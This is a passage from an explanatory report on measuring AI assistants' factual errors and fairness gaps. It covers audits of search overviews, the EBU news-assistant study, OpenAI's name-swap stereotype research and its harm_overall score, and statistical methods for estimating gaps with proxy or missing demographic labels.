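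Even this is generous, because the judge can only raise a false alarm on an overview whose claims are all supported. If 44% of the 25 were fully supported, as in the February results, the check included only 11 such overviews. With no mistakes in 11, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 24%. Applying the Rogan–Gladen correction with that rate and perfect sensitivity would reduce the share of correct overviews with an unsupported claim from 56% to 42%. The problem would still be common, but it may not affect a majority of correct overviews.

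The percentages also can't be shares of 25 overviews, since those would all be multiples of 4%. They are probably shares of claims, which would be more numerous, but claims from the same overview are not independent evidence.

Oumi gives less information about the model that judged correctness. It calls the model GPT-5 when describing the pipeline and GPT-4 when describing the hand check, and reports no error rate for it. If the model rejected 3% of correct answers and every wrong one, 6.2% of the answers would actually be wrong.

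### Linked passages and whole pages

HallOumi++ received only the linked passages and each page's title and address. Oumi acknowledges that Google's model may have used other parts of the page, or sources that the overview doesn't list. HallOumi++ would therefore count a claim as ungrounded if its only support was in the paragraph after the linked passage.

Xu and colleagues checked 98,020 claims against the full text of the cited pages. The claims came from 7,491 checkable overviews from March and April 2026, and 11.0% were unsupported, compared with 33% in Oumi's audit. The cited pages contradicted 2.7% of the claims, contradicted one another on 1.4%, and didn't mention 7.0%. People reviewed a sample of 100 verdicts and agreed with all 60 "unsupported" verdicts in it, which suggests that no more than about 5% of such verdicts are wrong.

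Full pages probably explain only part of the lower rate. About half of the trending queries concerned sport, whereas SimpleQA questions cover obscure facts. Xu and colleagues also split sentences into single facts, while Oumi describes checking each sentence, and checking larger units tends to raise the claim-level rate.

The two audits' results are much closer when measured per overview. Xu and colleagues found that 41.9% of overviews were fully supported, and Oumi found that 39% were both correct and fully supported. The trending overviews averaged 13 claims each, so even a low rate of unsupported claims left most of them with at least one.

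The 11.0% figure may be too high. The researchers' software didn't read social media pages, and if those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather pages had also often changed by the time the software saved them, so a correct temperature could look unsupported.

### From an error rate to errors per hour

The Times reported that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers every hour. Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, or about 571 million an hour, and applying the overviews' 9% error rate on SimpleQA gives about 51 million wrong answers. This calculation assumes that every search produces an overview and that overviews are wrong as often on ordinary searches as on SimpleQA.

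The first assumption is false. Xu and colleagues saw an overview on 13.7% of trending queries, though on 64.7% of those phrased as questions. The table shows the number of wrong overviews per hour, in millions, under different assumptions.

| Searches with an overview | 3% wrong | 9% wrong | 15% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.7% | 2.3 | 7.0 | 11.7 |
| 64.7% | 11.1 | 33.2 | 55.4 |
| 100% | 17.1 | 51.4 | 85.6 |

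If overviews appear on 13.7% of searches and have the error rate the Times used, they produce about 7 million wrong answers an hour, a seventh of the original estimate. But 13.7% isn't the share for all searches either. Xu and colleagues sent their queries from one region of the United States, with no browsing history, and they warn that trending queries may not represent less topical searches. The Decoder wrote of "millions" of wrong answers an hour, which is consistent with every combination in the table, while "tens of millions" requires some of the higher values. The Decoder also points out that the audit didn't compare overviews with ordinary search results, so even an exact total wouldn't show whether people end up worse informed.

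### Journalists as judges

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC had journalists judge answers instead of checking them against an answer key. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) covers the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked each assistant the same 30 news questions in 14 languages, including "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" The journalists then rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them.

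Reviewers assessed the answers for accuracy, sourcing, the separation of opinion from fact, editorialising and context. They counted an issue as "significant" if it materially affected that aspect of the answer. For accuracy, this meant an error that could materially mislead the reader. Overall, 45% of answers had at least one significant issue, and 81% had an issue of some kind. The 45% includes answers that gave no direct source or too little context, so it is not a hallucination rate. Significant accuracy problems, including inaccurate quotations, appeared in 20% of answers.

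The table gives the share of each assistant's answers that had a significant issue. The facts column is calculated from the EBU's published counts and leaves out the separate rating for quotations.

| Assistant | Any issue | Sourcing | Facts | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% | 10% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% | 23% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% | 13% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% | 10% |

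Gemini was by far the worst overall but had the lowest rate of significant factual errors. The difference between its rate and Perplexity's could easily be due to chance, but its rate was 6 points lower than ChatGPT's, which is more than the simple margin of error of about 4 points. Someone who read only the headline figure would conclude that Gemini got the news wrong twice as often as the others.

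The 45% figure also weights the four assistants equally. Without Gemini, it would be about 34%. If ChatGPT received 70% of news questions and the other three 10% each, the figure weighted by usage would be about 40%.

### How close the news test came to ordinary use

The EBU's questions are more natural than SimpleQA's because they came from real audience searches and weren't selected for difficulty. But the EBU preferred questions on which most of the broadcasters had published something. It also began each prompt with an instruction such as "Use NPR sources where possible", which few users would type. In one case, Gemini credited a claim to the Canadian broadcaster CBC but linked to NPR. The instruction to use CBC's reporting may have encouraged that mistake, so the sourcing results may not apply to questions without such an instruction. The broadcasters had also lifted any technical blocks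 that normally keep assistants away from their sites.

Thirty questions are a small sample of the news, however many answers they produce. Excluding sourcing problems, the share of answers with a significant issue ranged from 9% for the question about how many countries are hosting the 2026 World Cup to 48% for the question about whether Trump was starting a trade war. If answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.05, with about 90 answers per question, the 2,709 answers would give about as much information as 500 independent ones. The margin of error on the 45% figure would then grow from 1.9 to 4.4 percentage points.

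Journalists can judge whether an answer misleads by omission, which is hard to check against an answer key. But their employers compete with AI assistants for readers and want stricter rules for the assistants. Hiding the assistants' names prevents journalists from favouring one product over another, but they could still be too harsh on all of them. Project staff rechecked every significant issue for evidence, which should have removed some unfair verdicts.

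The share of answers with a significant issue ranged from 26% to 67% across 23 sets, which differed by language and broadcaster. Each set had only about 120 answers. If the true rate were 45% everywhere, chance alone would typically spread the sets from about 36% to 54%, so something else must have contributed. Different journalists rated each set, so a high rate could reflect a strict newsroom or an assistant that is poor at the local language. The EBU warns that it didn't design the study to compare languages or countries. Having bilingual journalists rate answers from two sets would help separate these explanations.

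The BBC had run a similar test before. Between the two rounds, the share of answers in its sample with a significant issue fell from 51% (of 362) to 37% (of 237), a drop of 14 points, plus or minus 8. Part of the improvement may come from easier questions, because the broadcasters had to choose the second round's questions further in advance, so fewer concerned fast-moving stories, on which assistants do badly.

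These results soon became dated because OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model during the test, with GPT-5 by the time the report appeared. The German broadcaster DW wrote in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* that the EBU and its members were looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. In July 2026, Advanced Television still cited the 2025 figures in *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*.

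Outsiders can make their audits more useful by reporting errors separately for each kind of question. Suppose an assistant is wrong on 3% of questions about settled facts and 15% of those about recent events. Its overall error rate is 4.2% if a tenth of users' questions concern recent events and 9% if half do. An outside auditor can measure the error rate for each kind of question, but can't calculate the overall rate unless the operator discloses how often users ask each kind.

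## What counts as a fairness gap in open-ended chat?

Researchers designed most measures of algorithmic fairness for decisions with two outcomes, such as granting or refusing a loan. The simplest is demographic parity, which requires the same approval rate in every group:

$$P(\text{approved}\mid A) = P(\text{approved}\mid B).$$

If a bank approves 60% of applicants from group A and 45% from group B, the gap is 15 percentage points. This comparison makes sense because all the applicants want the same thing and the bank either grants it or doesn't.

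One chat user asks for a cover letter and another wants to know why a program crashes, so there is no shared outcome, such as a bank's approval, to compare across groups. A chatbot's answer also mostly affects the person who asked, whereas a bank's software judges applicants who never use it. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, an OpenAI study of ChatGPT, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) call fairness towards the user "first-person fairness" and point out that demographic parity applies only where there is a classification decision.

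An evaluator can classify open-ended replies by asking a yes-or-no question about each one, such as whether it contains a false claim or whether the model refused. The evaluator can then apply the parity formula to these labels to compare rates across groups. But if the rates differ, the cause may be the model or the questions each group asked.

### Differences and ratios

Let $E_A$ and $E_B$ be the shares of answers with at least one factual error among real users in groups A and B. The observed gap between the groups is either a difference or a ratio:

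$$\Delta_{\text{obs}} = E_B - E_A \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{E_B}{E_A}.$$

The same fairness gap can look small as a difference in error rates and large as a ratio. If group A gets errors in 1% of answers and group B in 2%, the difference is one percentage point, but the ratio is 2. Rates of 30% and 31% have the same difference and a ratio of only 1.03. The ratio also depends on whether the evaluator counts wrong answers or right ones. In the first example, group B gets twice as many wrong answers per question but only about 1% fewer right ones (98% against 99%). The difference is one point either way.

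The difference between the groups' error rates is usually better for estimating total harm. Group B receives 200,000 of the hypothetical assistant's answers each month, so one extra percentage point means 2,000 more wrong answers. The ratio is more informative when errors are rare and serious. If 0.1% of group A's answers and 0.3% of group B's contain a dangerous error, the gap is only 0.2 percentage points, but group B faces three times the risk. Publishing both groups' rates lets readers calculate either measure.

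A judge's mistakes distort the ratio more than the difference. With the earlier judge, which has 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity, true rates of 1% and 2% become apparent rates of 5.75% and 6.5%. The difference shrinks by a quarter, to 0.75 points, but the ratio falls from 2 to 1.13. An operator that reported the uncorrected ratio would conclude that the two groups got almost equally reliable answers.

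### Gaps in quality

An answer can be free of errors and still be vague, incomplete or rude. To capture this, an evaluator can score each reply, for example from 1 to 5, and compare the groups' averages:

$$\Delta_Q = \bar Q_A - \bar Q_B.$$

A single score can hide differences that cancel out. If group B's answers score 0.3 points lower than group A's for detail and 0.3 points higher for tone, both groups have the same average. It may also be unclear which answer is better. Simpler language helps someone new to a subject but may seem condescending to an expert, so an evaluator who finds that one group gets simpler answers still has to decide whether that is a disadvantage.

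### Changing only the name

The counterfactual gap compares answers to the same prompt when only a cue to the user's group, such as a name, changes. Name swaps come from research on hiring. In an experiment published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers fictitious job applications, and those with white-sounding names were 50% more likely to get a callback than those with distinctly Black-sounding names.

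For a chatbot, let $x$ be a prompt, $y$ the reply and $s(y)$ any score of the reply, such as 1 if it contains an error and 0 if it doesn't. If $A$ and $B$ now stand for names typical of each group, the gap is

$$\Delta_{\text{cf}} = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\,\mathbb{E}[s(y)\mid x,B] - \mathbb{E}[s(y)\mid x,A]\,\Big].$$

The inner averages are there because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. The outer average is over the prompts that users send.

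The observed and counterfactual gaps can be very different. In an earlier example, 24% of the invented assistant's answers on medicine and law contained an error, compared with 4% of the rest. Suppose these subjects make up 5% of group A's questions and 30% of group B's, and names have no effect on the model's answers. Group A's error rate is then $0.05 \times 24\% + 0.95 \times 4\% = 5\%$, and group B's is $0.30 \times 24\% + 0.70 \times 4\% = 10\%$. The observed gap is 5 points, and the counterfactual gap is zero.

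A model can also treat one group worse without producing an observed gap. Suppose 10% of group A's questions and 5% of group B's concern medicine or law, and a name typical of group B raises the error rate on every question by one percentage point. Both groups then get errors in 6% of answers, so the observed gap is zero.

### Why reverse stereotypes are subtracted

Some harmful differences don't involve an error or a lower score. If a model suggests nursing to Mary and medicine to John, both answers may be accurate and well written. An evaluator has to compare them to notice the stereotype, and one pair is weak evidence because the model might suggest nursing to John on the next attempt.

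Eloundou and colleagues illustrate this with a prompt asking for five simple projects for "ece", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. ChatGPT chose education in about half of its replies to a user named Ashley and about 5% of those to a user named Anthony. When the researchers changed "5" to "some" in the prompt, the difference between the names disappeared.

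Imagine first that both names got education half the time. In a quarter of random pairs, the woman would get education and the man engineering, which looks like a stereotype. In another quarter, they would get the reverse. Counting only the first pattern would give a stereotype rate of 25% for a model that ignored the name. The study therefore subtracts the reverse rate from the forward rate:

$$H = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h_F(x) - h_R(x)\big],$$

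where $h_F(x)$ is the chance that a pair of replies to prompt $x$ fits a harmful stereotype and $h_R(x)$ is the chance that it fits the same stereotype with the names exchanged. In the imagined case, $H$ is zero. With the actual replies, the forward rate is about $0.5 \times 0.95 = 47.5\%$ and the reverse rate about $0.5 \times 0.05 = 2.5\%$, so the net rate for this prompt is 45%, if the judge flags every such pair.

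That 45% is also the difference between the two names' chances of getting an education reply (50% minus 5%). When replies fall into just two types, the net stereotype rate equals the demographic parity gap measured on one prompt. The side-by-side comparison extends this measure to replies that nobody has sorted into types beforehand.

Subtraction also cancels some of the judge's errors. Suppose the true net rate is 0.1%, and the judge wrongly flags another 1% of pairs, half in each direction. It reports 0.6% forward and 0.5% reverse, so the net rate is still 0.1%. A hallucination rate involves no subtraction, so the same share of false flags would raise it from 0.1% to about 1.1%. But if the judge mistakes a harmless difference for a stereotype, and that difference does depend on the name, the errors all fall in one direction and subtraction doesn't remove them.

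### OpenAI's study of names

The study used prompts that ChatGPT Plus subscribers sent between late 2023 and 9 January 2024. GPT-4o sorted about 11.4 million English prompts by purpose. About 30% fit one of 66 common tasks, such as writing a story or debugging code, in nine domains: art, business and marketing, education, employment, entertainment, health, law, technology and travel. The researchers kept up to 20,000 prompts per task, plus a random sample of all prompts, 1.1 million in total.

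They then had six OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1-preview, write new replies as if the user had a different name. They used 30 names to compare women and men, and 320 for comparisons that also covered race (Asian, Black, Hispanic and White). For each prompt, the software drew two names per group, which gives four pairs of replies for any two groups. They included only the user's first message, because a different first reply might have changed what the user wrote next.

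To protect privacy, only the judge read the private chats, after software had removed personal details. It compared each pair of replies twice, once in each order, with no indication of which name had produced which reply. In early trials that included this information, it labelled almost any difference as a harmful stereotype, and it often contradicted itself by doing so again when the researchers swapped the names. Hiding the names reduced the problem.

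GPT-4o also rated GPT-4o mini's replies on nine criteria, including accuracy, completeness and tone. Its ratings showed no statistically significant difference by gender or race in 100,000 random chats. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024), a summary for the public, concludes that "accuracy and hallucination rates were consistent across groups".

The strength of this result as evidence about hallucination depends on how well GPT-4o recognised false claims. With 100,000 replies per group and an error rate of 6%, the margin of error on a difference is about 0.2 percentage points, so a perfect judge would have detected small gaps. But if GPT-4o's $J$ (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) were 0.2, a true gap of one point would appear as 0.2 points and could easily be mistaken for chance. The result is good evidence that names made no large difference to the qualities GPT-4o can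 assess, but weaker evidence about factual errors.

The net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% of pairs in random chats. Rates were higher for open-ended writing, where the model has the most freedom. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, had a rate above 2% for story writing, while every other model stayed below 1% on every task. For GPT-4o mini, reverse stereotypes were only about a tenth as common as forward ones, so subtracting them made little difference to the totals. Most of what the judge flagged was related to the name.

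A rate of 0.1% means that among a thousand pairs of replies to the same prompts, with one reply in each pair going to a woman and the other to a man, about one more pair would fit a stereotype than reverse it. The rate applies only to chats in which the model has the user's name, which were about 15% of ChatGPT's chats at the time. The rate across all chats would be below 0.015% if the others contained no cue to gender, but some surely did, since people mention their families, jobs and health. The study couldn't measure the effect of such details, because it filtered out the few prompts that implied the user's gender or race.

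How the model receives the name also matters. ChatGPT can store it in Memory, a feature that keeps notes between chats, or read it from Custom Instructions, a profile that the user writes. Across tasks, GPT-4o mini's stereotype rates were about twice as high with Memory as with Custom Instructions, possibly because the system prompt for Custom Instructions includes a statement that the profile is irrelevant to 99% of requests.

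The researchers also had GPT-4o look for differences that weren't necessarily harmful. GPT-4o mini used simpler language with users who had women's names in 52.1% of pairs (50% would mean no difference), and more often wrote them stories with a female main character. Users may differ on whether they welcome such a story. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge arguments both for ignoring names, which are an unreliable guide to who someone is, and for personalising answers to make them more useful on average. They also note that a chatbot that never replied would have no name bias, so a low rate needs a measure of usefulness alongside it.

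### Checking the judge on stereotypes

The researchers couldn't show private chats to outsiders, so they tested the judge on replies to prompts from WildChat and another public collection. For gender, crowd workers rated 50 pairs, following much the same instructions as GPT-4o. For each racial comparison, the raters were split evenly between the two groups. The table gives the figures from the 2025 conference version of the paper.

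| Comparison | Correlation between judge and people | Same direction |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 0.86 | 90% |
| Asian and White | 0.75 | 68% |
| Black and White | 0.67 | 74% |
| Hispanic and White | 0.34 | 42% |

With 50 pairs, the 95% interval for the gender correlation is about 0.76 to 0.92, which is strong agreement. But the researchers chose those pairs to cover the whole range of the judge's ratings, so extreme cases were far more common than in ordinary chats. Correlations are usually higher in such samples, and the check is little help in estimating how often the judge misses a mild stereotype in an ordinary reply.

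Agreement on race was weaker, so the results on race are less certain. The judge found fewer racial stereotypes than gender stereotypes in most domains, though not in travel, either because there were fewer or because GPT-4o was worse at recognising them. The "same direction" column makes the judge look worse than it is, because many pairs had ratings close to zero, where direction means little.

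For the conference version, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2025) also tried judges from other developers and concluded that none agreed with people substantially better than GPT-4o did. That is true for gender, where the correlation was 0.85 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.84 for Llama 3.1 70B. But for the Hispanic and White comparison, Llama 3.1 405B had a correlation of 0.69, twice GPT-4o's. Some of that difference may be chance because there were so few pairs, but an operator still has good reason to try a different judge for each comparison.

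GPT-4o was also unreliable as a judge of style. Its judgments of which reply used simpler language had a correlation of 0.48 with people's. In one pair, where both replies corrected the grammar of a short sentence, GPT-4o rated one as certainly simpler, while 55% of people's ratings favoured the other. The researchers therefore treat the finding that women's names get simpler language as a demonstration of the method.

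In fact-checking, an expert who approves a false claim is wrong, whatever other experts think. There is no comparable outside fact about whether a pair of replies reflects a harmful stereotype, so the average view of a varied group of people comes close to defining one. If the group changes, the measured rate may change, even if the judge and the model stay the same.

### The harm_overall score

OpenAI added the method to its standard model tests in 2024. Its recent system cards use the version with difficult prompts described earlier. The user gives a name (e.g. "Hi, I'm Ashley") and makes a request (e.g. "Write a fairytale"), and GPT-4o compares the replies. OpenAI divides the score by ten and calls the result harm_overall. The table combines results from the GPT-5.5 card and OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026). The last column shows the original score, which is harm_overall multiplied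 by ten.

| Model | harm_overall | Before division |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 0.0128 | 0.128 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.0100 | 0.100 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.0088 | 0.088 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0112 | 0.112 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.0093 | 0.093 |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 0.0072 | 0.072 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 0.0101 | 0.101 |

The card for GPT-5.6 describes the same test with the same judge and divisor, but OpenAI presents the results only as a chart.

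If harm_overall is a share of pairs, like the 2024 measure, a score of 0.0112 means 1.12%, more than ten times the rate of under 0.1% the original study found in random chats. The newer models could be more biased, but the 2024 results give no reason to expect that, since the oldest model was the worst. The new test may also draw out more bias because the user gives a name immediately before the request. Another possibility is that the divisor of ten is too small. It would have to be between about 90 and 130 for the first four models in the table to have a rate of 0.1% in ordinary chats. OpenAI doesn't show in the GPT-5.5 card how it arrived at ten.

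Dividing every score by the same number doesn't change the ranking of the models, but it can misstate how much a model has improved in use. Suppose prompts like those in the test make up 5% of traffic and produce half of all harmful stereotypes. A model with a net rate of 10% on these prompts has an overall rate of 1%, so dividing by ten gives the right answer. Its successor halves the rate on these prompts but has the same rate on all others. Its harm_overall falls by half, to 0.5%, but its true overall rate falls only to 0.75%.

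OpenAI could avoid the divisor by repeating its 2024 random-sample test, which used 20,000 chats. At a net rate of 0.1%, 20,000 pairs would give a margin of error of about 0.04 percentage points.

Comparisons between the scores are also uncertain. GPT-5.5 Instant's score is 40% higher than GPT-5.3 Instant's, but OpenAI found no meaningful difference because the confidence intervals overlap. Two intervals can overlap even when the difference between the scores is larger than its margin of error. If the set has 600 prompts, each contributes one pair of replies, and reverse stereotypes are negligible, the interval before division is 0.128 ± 0.027 for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 0.088 ± 0.023 for GPT-5.4 Thinking. These intervals overlap, but the difference of 0.040 exceeds its margin of 0.035. Under the same assumptions, the increase between the two Instant models would be just within its margin, so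 OpenAI's conclusion seems reasonable there. An interval for the difference itself, calculated prompt by prompt, would make that conclusion more convincing.

Keeping GPT-4o as the judge ensures that a change in the score doesn't come from a new judge. But the evidence the cards cite for its reliability, the 2024 comparison with people, used replies from much older models. Newer models may express stereotypes in ways that GPT-4o is worse at detecting, such as through small choices in a long story. A developer that uses the same judge for years may also remove only the stereotypes that judge can detect. The scores haven't fallen steadily, so there is little sign of this so far. Asking people to rate a fresh sample of pairs from each new model would test both possibilities at a modest cost.

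### What a name swap misses

The main objection to name swaps is that real groups also differ in how they write and what they ask about. Eloundou and colleagues state that their method can't detect biases that arise from these differences, and they mention other research that found GPT-4 gave less accurate answers to users with limited English. Swapping names wouldn't reveal that gap, because a user whose English the model misinterprets gets a worse answer under any name.

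Suppose half of group B's users and none of group A's write in a dialect. The model makes errors in 8% of its answers to questions in the dialect, compared with 4% for the same questions in standard English. Group A's error rate is then 4% and group B's is 6%. A name swap finds no gap, because changing the name that comes with a prompt doesn't change the dialect it's written in.

Name swaps isolate the model's own response to the cue. Because the prompts are identical, neither topic nor writing style can explain a difference in the replies, provided that the evaluator has averaged out random variation. Without a swap, a 5-point gap between groups might come from the model, from harder questions or from both, and an operator can't tell from the number alone what to fix. But the study shows only that, for the prompts it covered, changing the stored name seldom produced a harmful stereotype,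 which is a narrower conclusion than "ChatGPT treats women and men equally".

Operators can also compare real users within each topic. In the example with medicine and law, this reduces the gap from 5 points to zero, which correctly shows that the groups' different questions caused it. In the dialect example, comparing within topics still finds the 2-point gap. But if the operator also compares only users who write in the same style, the gap disappears, because the adjustment removes the difference in style that causes the harm. An operator therefore has to decide whether a difference between groups is a fair reason for worse answers before adjusting for it.

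Even a difference in topics doesn't always make a gap in error rates fair. Group B might ask more about the laws of a small country, where the model makes more errors because its training data contained few texts on the subject. Better training or a search tool could reduce those errors and shrink the observed gap, though the counterfactual gap would be zero before and after the change.

Researchers can extend the counterfactual method beyond names. Eloundou and colleagues published the system prompt that passes a user's profile to the model, so outsiders can replace "My name is Ashley" with an age, a religion or a disability and compare the replies through the API. Dialect is harder to test this way because rewriting a prompt in another dialect can also change its meaning.

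To measure an observed gap, the operator needs to know something about its users. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) argues that companies that deploy these systems are well placed to provide this information because they are closest to the users. It recommends that they disclose information about their users and about personalisation, and evaluate fairness at several levels, rather than be required to meet a prescribed outcome.

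## How can a gap be measured when users' groups are unknown?

To calculate an observed gap, an operator has to sort its users into groups, but it rarely has the information to do so. A chat product can work without knowing anyone's race, disability or education, so operators seldom ask about them at sign-up. Many people would also rather not say. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the research, mentions job applicants who withhold their gender in fields dominated by the other sex because they fear discrimination. In some settings, the law also restricts asking for this information.

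### What operators use instead

The most direct substitute is a voluntary survey that asks users which groups they belong to. Users who answer may differ from those who don't, and the operator has to store sensitive information about respondents, but at least respondents know the operator has it.

Operators can also link accounts to outside records. Chatterji and colleagues did this to study the jobs and education of ChatGPT users. According to a summary from Harvard, an outside vendor held the data, and the researchers could run only pre-approved queries that returned totals. The United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* gives the minimum group size as 100 users. That limit does little to hinder a fairness audit, since even 100 answers with a 6% error rate have a margin of error of nearly 5 percentage points. The drawbacks are that people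 without a matching record are left out, and that someone has to connect private chats to real identities.

Other methods produce a proxy label, which is a guess at a user's group. OpenAI guesses gender from first names. Among users whose names it could classify as masculine or feminine, *How people are using ChatGPT* reports that the share with typically feminine names rose from 37% in January 2024 to 52% in July 2025. For race, US lenders and regulators often use Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines census figures on surnames and neighbourhoods into a probability for each race. Names and addresses are poor evidence of race for people who took a spouse's surname or live where their group is a minority. Users aren't asked for their race, so they don't know that anyone has sorted them by it.

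The log already records language, so the operator can check whether Spanish speakers get worse answers without a proxy. Language becomes a proxy when it stands for ethnicity or nationality, and then it misses everyone in the group who writes in standard English. A model can also guess a user's group from the text of their chats. This method covers the most people, but it is also the most intrusive, because it creates a record of someone's likely religion or disability that they may never have chosen to disclose. It can also bias the measured gap, because the text used to guess the group also determines how hard the question is to answer.

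### How wrong labels shrink a gap

Suppose 5% of answers to group A and 10% of answers to group B contain an error, and the operator has only proxy labels. Of the answers labelled "A", a share $r_A$ really went to group A, and of those labelled "B", a share $r_B$ really went to group B. Assume that within each true group, wrongly labelled users get errors as often as correctly labelled ones. Each label then covers a mixture of the two groups, and the measured gap is

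$$[r_B E_B + (1-r_B)E_A] - [r_A E_A + (1-r_A)E_B] = (r_A+r_B-1)(E_B-E_A).$$

If 90% of the "A" labels and 70% of the "B" labels are right, the measured gap is 0.6 times the true gap. A true gap of 5 points then appears as 3 points, with error rates of 5.5% for answers labeled "A" and 8.5% for answers labeled "B". The earlier judge, with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity, would shrink the measured gap further to 2.25 points, even if it were equally accurate for both groups.

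Dividing by 0.6 recovers the true gap, but it also widens the margin of error. With 1,000 perfectly checked answers and known groups, the operator would find a gap of 5 points with a margin of error of 4.4 points. With proxy labels and the correction, the margin would be 7.5 points, and the operator would need nearly three times as many answers to reduce it to 4.4.

The correction factor also depends on group sizes. If group B makes up 20% of users, the labels in this example correctly identify 58% of its members and 94% of group A's. In a country where group B is only 5% of users, just a third of the "B" labels produced by the same method would be correct, and a 5-point gap would appear as 1.5 points. An operator therefore shouldn't reuse a correction factor from one market in another.

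### When the label and the error have a common cause

The formula fails if whatever determines the label also affects the error rate. In the earlier dialect example, the true gap is 2 points, because half of group B's users write in a dialect that raises the error rate from 4% to 8%. If the operator labels dialect writers "B" and everyone else "A", the measured gap is 4 points (8% against 4%). The correction would move the estimate even further from the true gap, to 4.5 points if group B is a fifth of users.

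The bias can also go the other way. Suppose instead that group B is users with a disability, and a model labels users by what they mention in chats. Half of group B mention their disability, and the assistant takes it into account and makes errors in 4% of its answers to them, the same rate as for group A. The other half don't mention it, and the assistant makes errors in 8% of its answers to them. The true gap is again 2 points, but the error rate is 4.0% for users labelled "B" and 4.4% for those labelled "A", so group B wrongly appears to get slightly better answers.

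*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) analyses this problem in lending. In its first example, a rich neighbourhood has 70 people from group A and 30 from group B, and a poor one has the reverse. A bank approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one, so the true approval rates are 70% for group A and 30% for group B. Labelling each person by their neighbourhood's majority group makes this 40-point gap appear to be 100 points. In the second example, the bank approves group B more often than group A within each neighbourhood, and a true gap of 10 points appears as 46.

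They propose a weighted estimate that counts each person partly in both groups. Someone in the rich neighbourhood counts as 0.7 of a person in group A and 0.3 in group B. This gives exactly 40 points in the first example and about 18 in the second. If $Z$ is the proxy and $Y$ the outcome, the bias in the estimated rate for group $u$ approaches

$$-\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\text{Cov}(\mathbb{1}[\text{group}=u],\,Y \mid Z)\big]}{P(\text{group}=u)}$$

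as the sample grows. The covariance is zero if people with the same proxy value have the same outcomes on average, whatever their group. For a chat assistant, this means that two users with the same name and postcode must be equally likely to get an error even if they belong to different groups. If group B's users fare worse than group A's users who share their name and postcode, the weighted estimate understates the gap, and that may be just the kind of unfairness the operator is looking for.

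Chen and colleagues tested both methods on about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, in which applicants had stated their race. They used only the racial make-up of each applicant's census tract as a proxy. Assigning labels overstated the gaps in approval between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, while the weighted estimate understated them. Raising the certainty required for a label from 50% to 90% made the overstatement worse and increased the share of applicants without a label from 6.5% to 63%. The lower threshold did better only because two opposite biases partly cancelled, which might not happen with other data.

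These biases matter in practice because US regulators used BISG in a car-loan case against Ally Bank that ended in a $98 million settlement. Studies of mortgage data had found that such methods tend to exaggerate gaps.

### The range of possible gaps

With labels that are 90% and 70% right, the hypothetical operator could report a gap of 3 points from the raw labels, 5 from the corrected ones or 1.6 from the weighted method. Each figure is correct under a different assumption, none of which the operator can test without knowing some users' true groups. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019) prove in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* that even unlimited data of this kind can't determine the gap unless the proxy perfectly predicts either the group or the outcome. They instead calculate every gap consistent with the data.

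Take all answers with the same proxy label. Let $e$ be the share that contain an error and $b$ the share that went to group B. The share that did both must lie between

$$\max(0,\;e+b-1) \quad\text{and}\quad \min(e,\,b).$$

Among the answers labelled "A", 5.5% contain an error and 10% went to group B, so group B could have received all of these errors or none. The same is true of the errors in answers labelled "B". Overall, group B's error rate could be anything from 0% to 30%, and the gap could be anything from −7.5 to +30 percentage points.

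The range is wide because errors are rarer than wrong labels, so the mislabelled users could account for all the errors under the "A" label. If 99% of the "A" labels and 97% of the "B" labels were right, the range would shrink to between 1.0 and 9.7 points, and the operator would know that group B gets worse answers.

Kallus and colleagues found a similar contrast in real data. For 14,903 mortgage applications, they used county, income or both as proxies for race. All the ranges contained the true gap, but they were wide and included zero, and adding income to county barely helped. They also used genetic variants as the proxy in data on 4,891 patients to study software that recommends doses of the blood thinner warfarin. This time the range was narrow enough to show that the software was less likely to recognise a need for a high dose in Asian patients than in others. But genetic data are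 at least as sensitive as data on race, so a proxy good enough to show a gap may do little to protect privacy.

Asking a random sample of users which group they belong to would help more than collecting more guesses. The operator could then check whether correctly and wrongly labelled members of the same group get errors equally often. The operator may not need to label individuals, though. *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021) uses quantification, which estimates how common a group is in a set of people. If group B makes up a fifth of users but receives a third of all wrong answers, and 6% of answers are wrong, its error rate is $0.06 \times (1/3)/0.2 = 10\%$. The estimated shares still have to be accurate, but the operator doesn't have to store a guess about each user.

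### When only some users state their group

Operators often know the group of only some users. Wang and colleagues cite a finding that only 14% of teenage users share complete profiles on Meta. If whether users disclose their group is unrelated to anything else, those who do are a smaller random sample.

A lower response rate in one group doesn't bias the estimated gap as long as the respondents in each group are typical of that group. Suppose group A is 80% of users and group B is 20%, and 40% of group A but 10% of group B answer a survey. Group B will then be 6% of respondents, so the estimate of its error rate will be less precise, but the gap will still be right on average.

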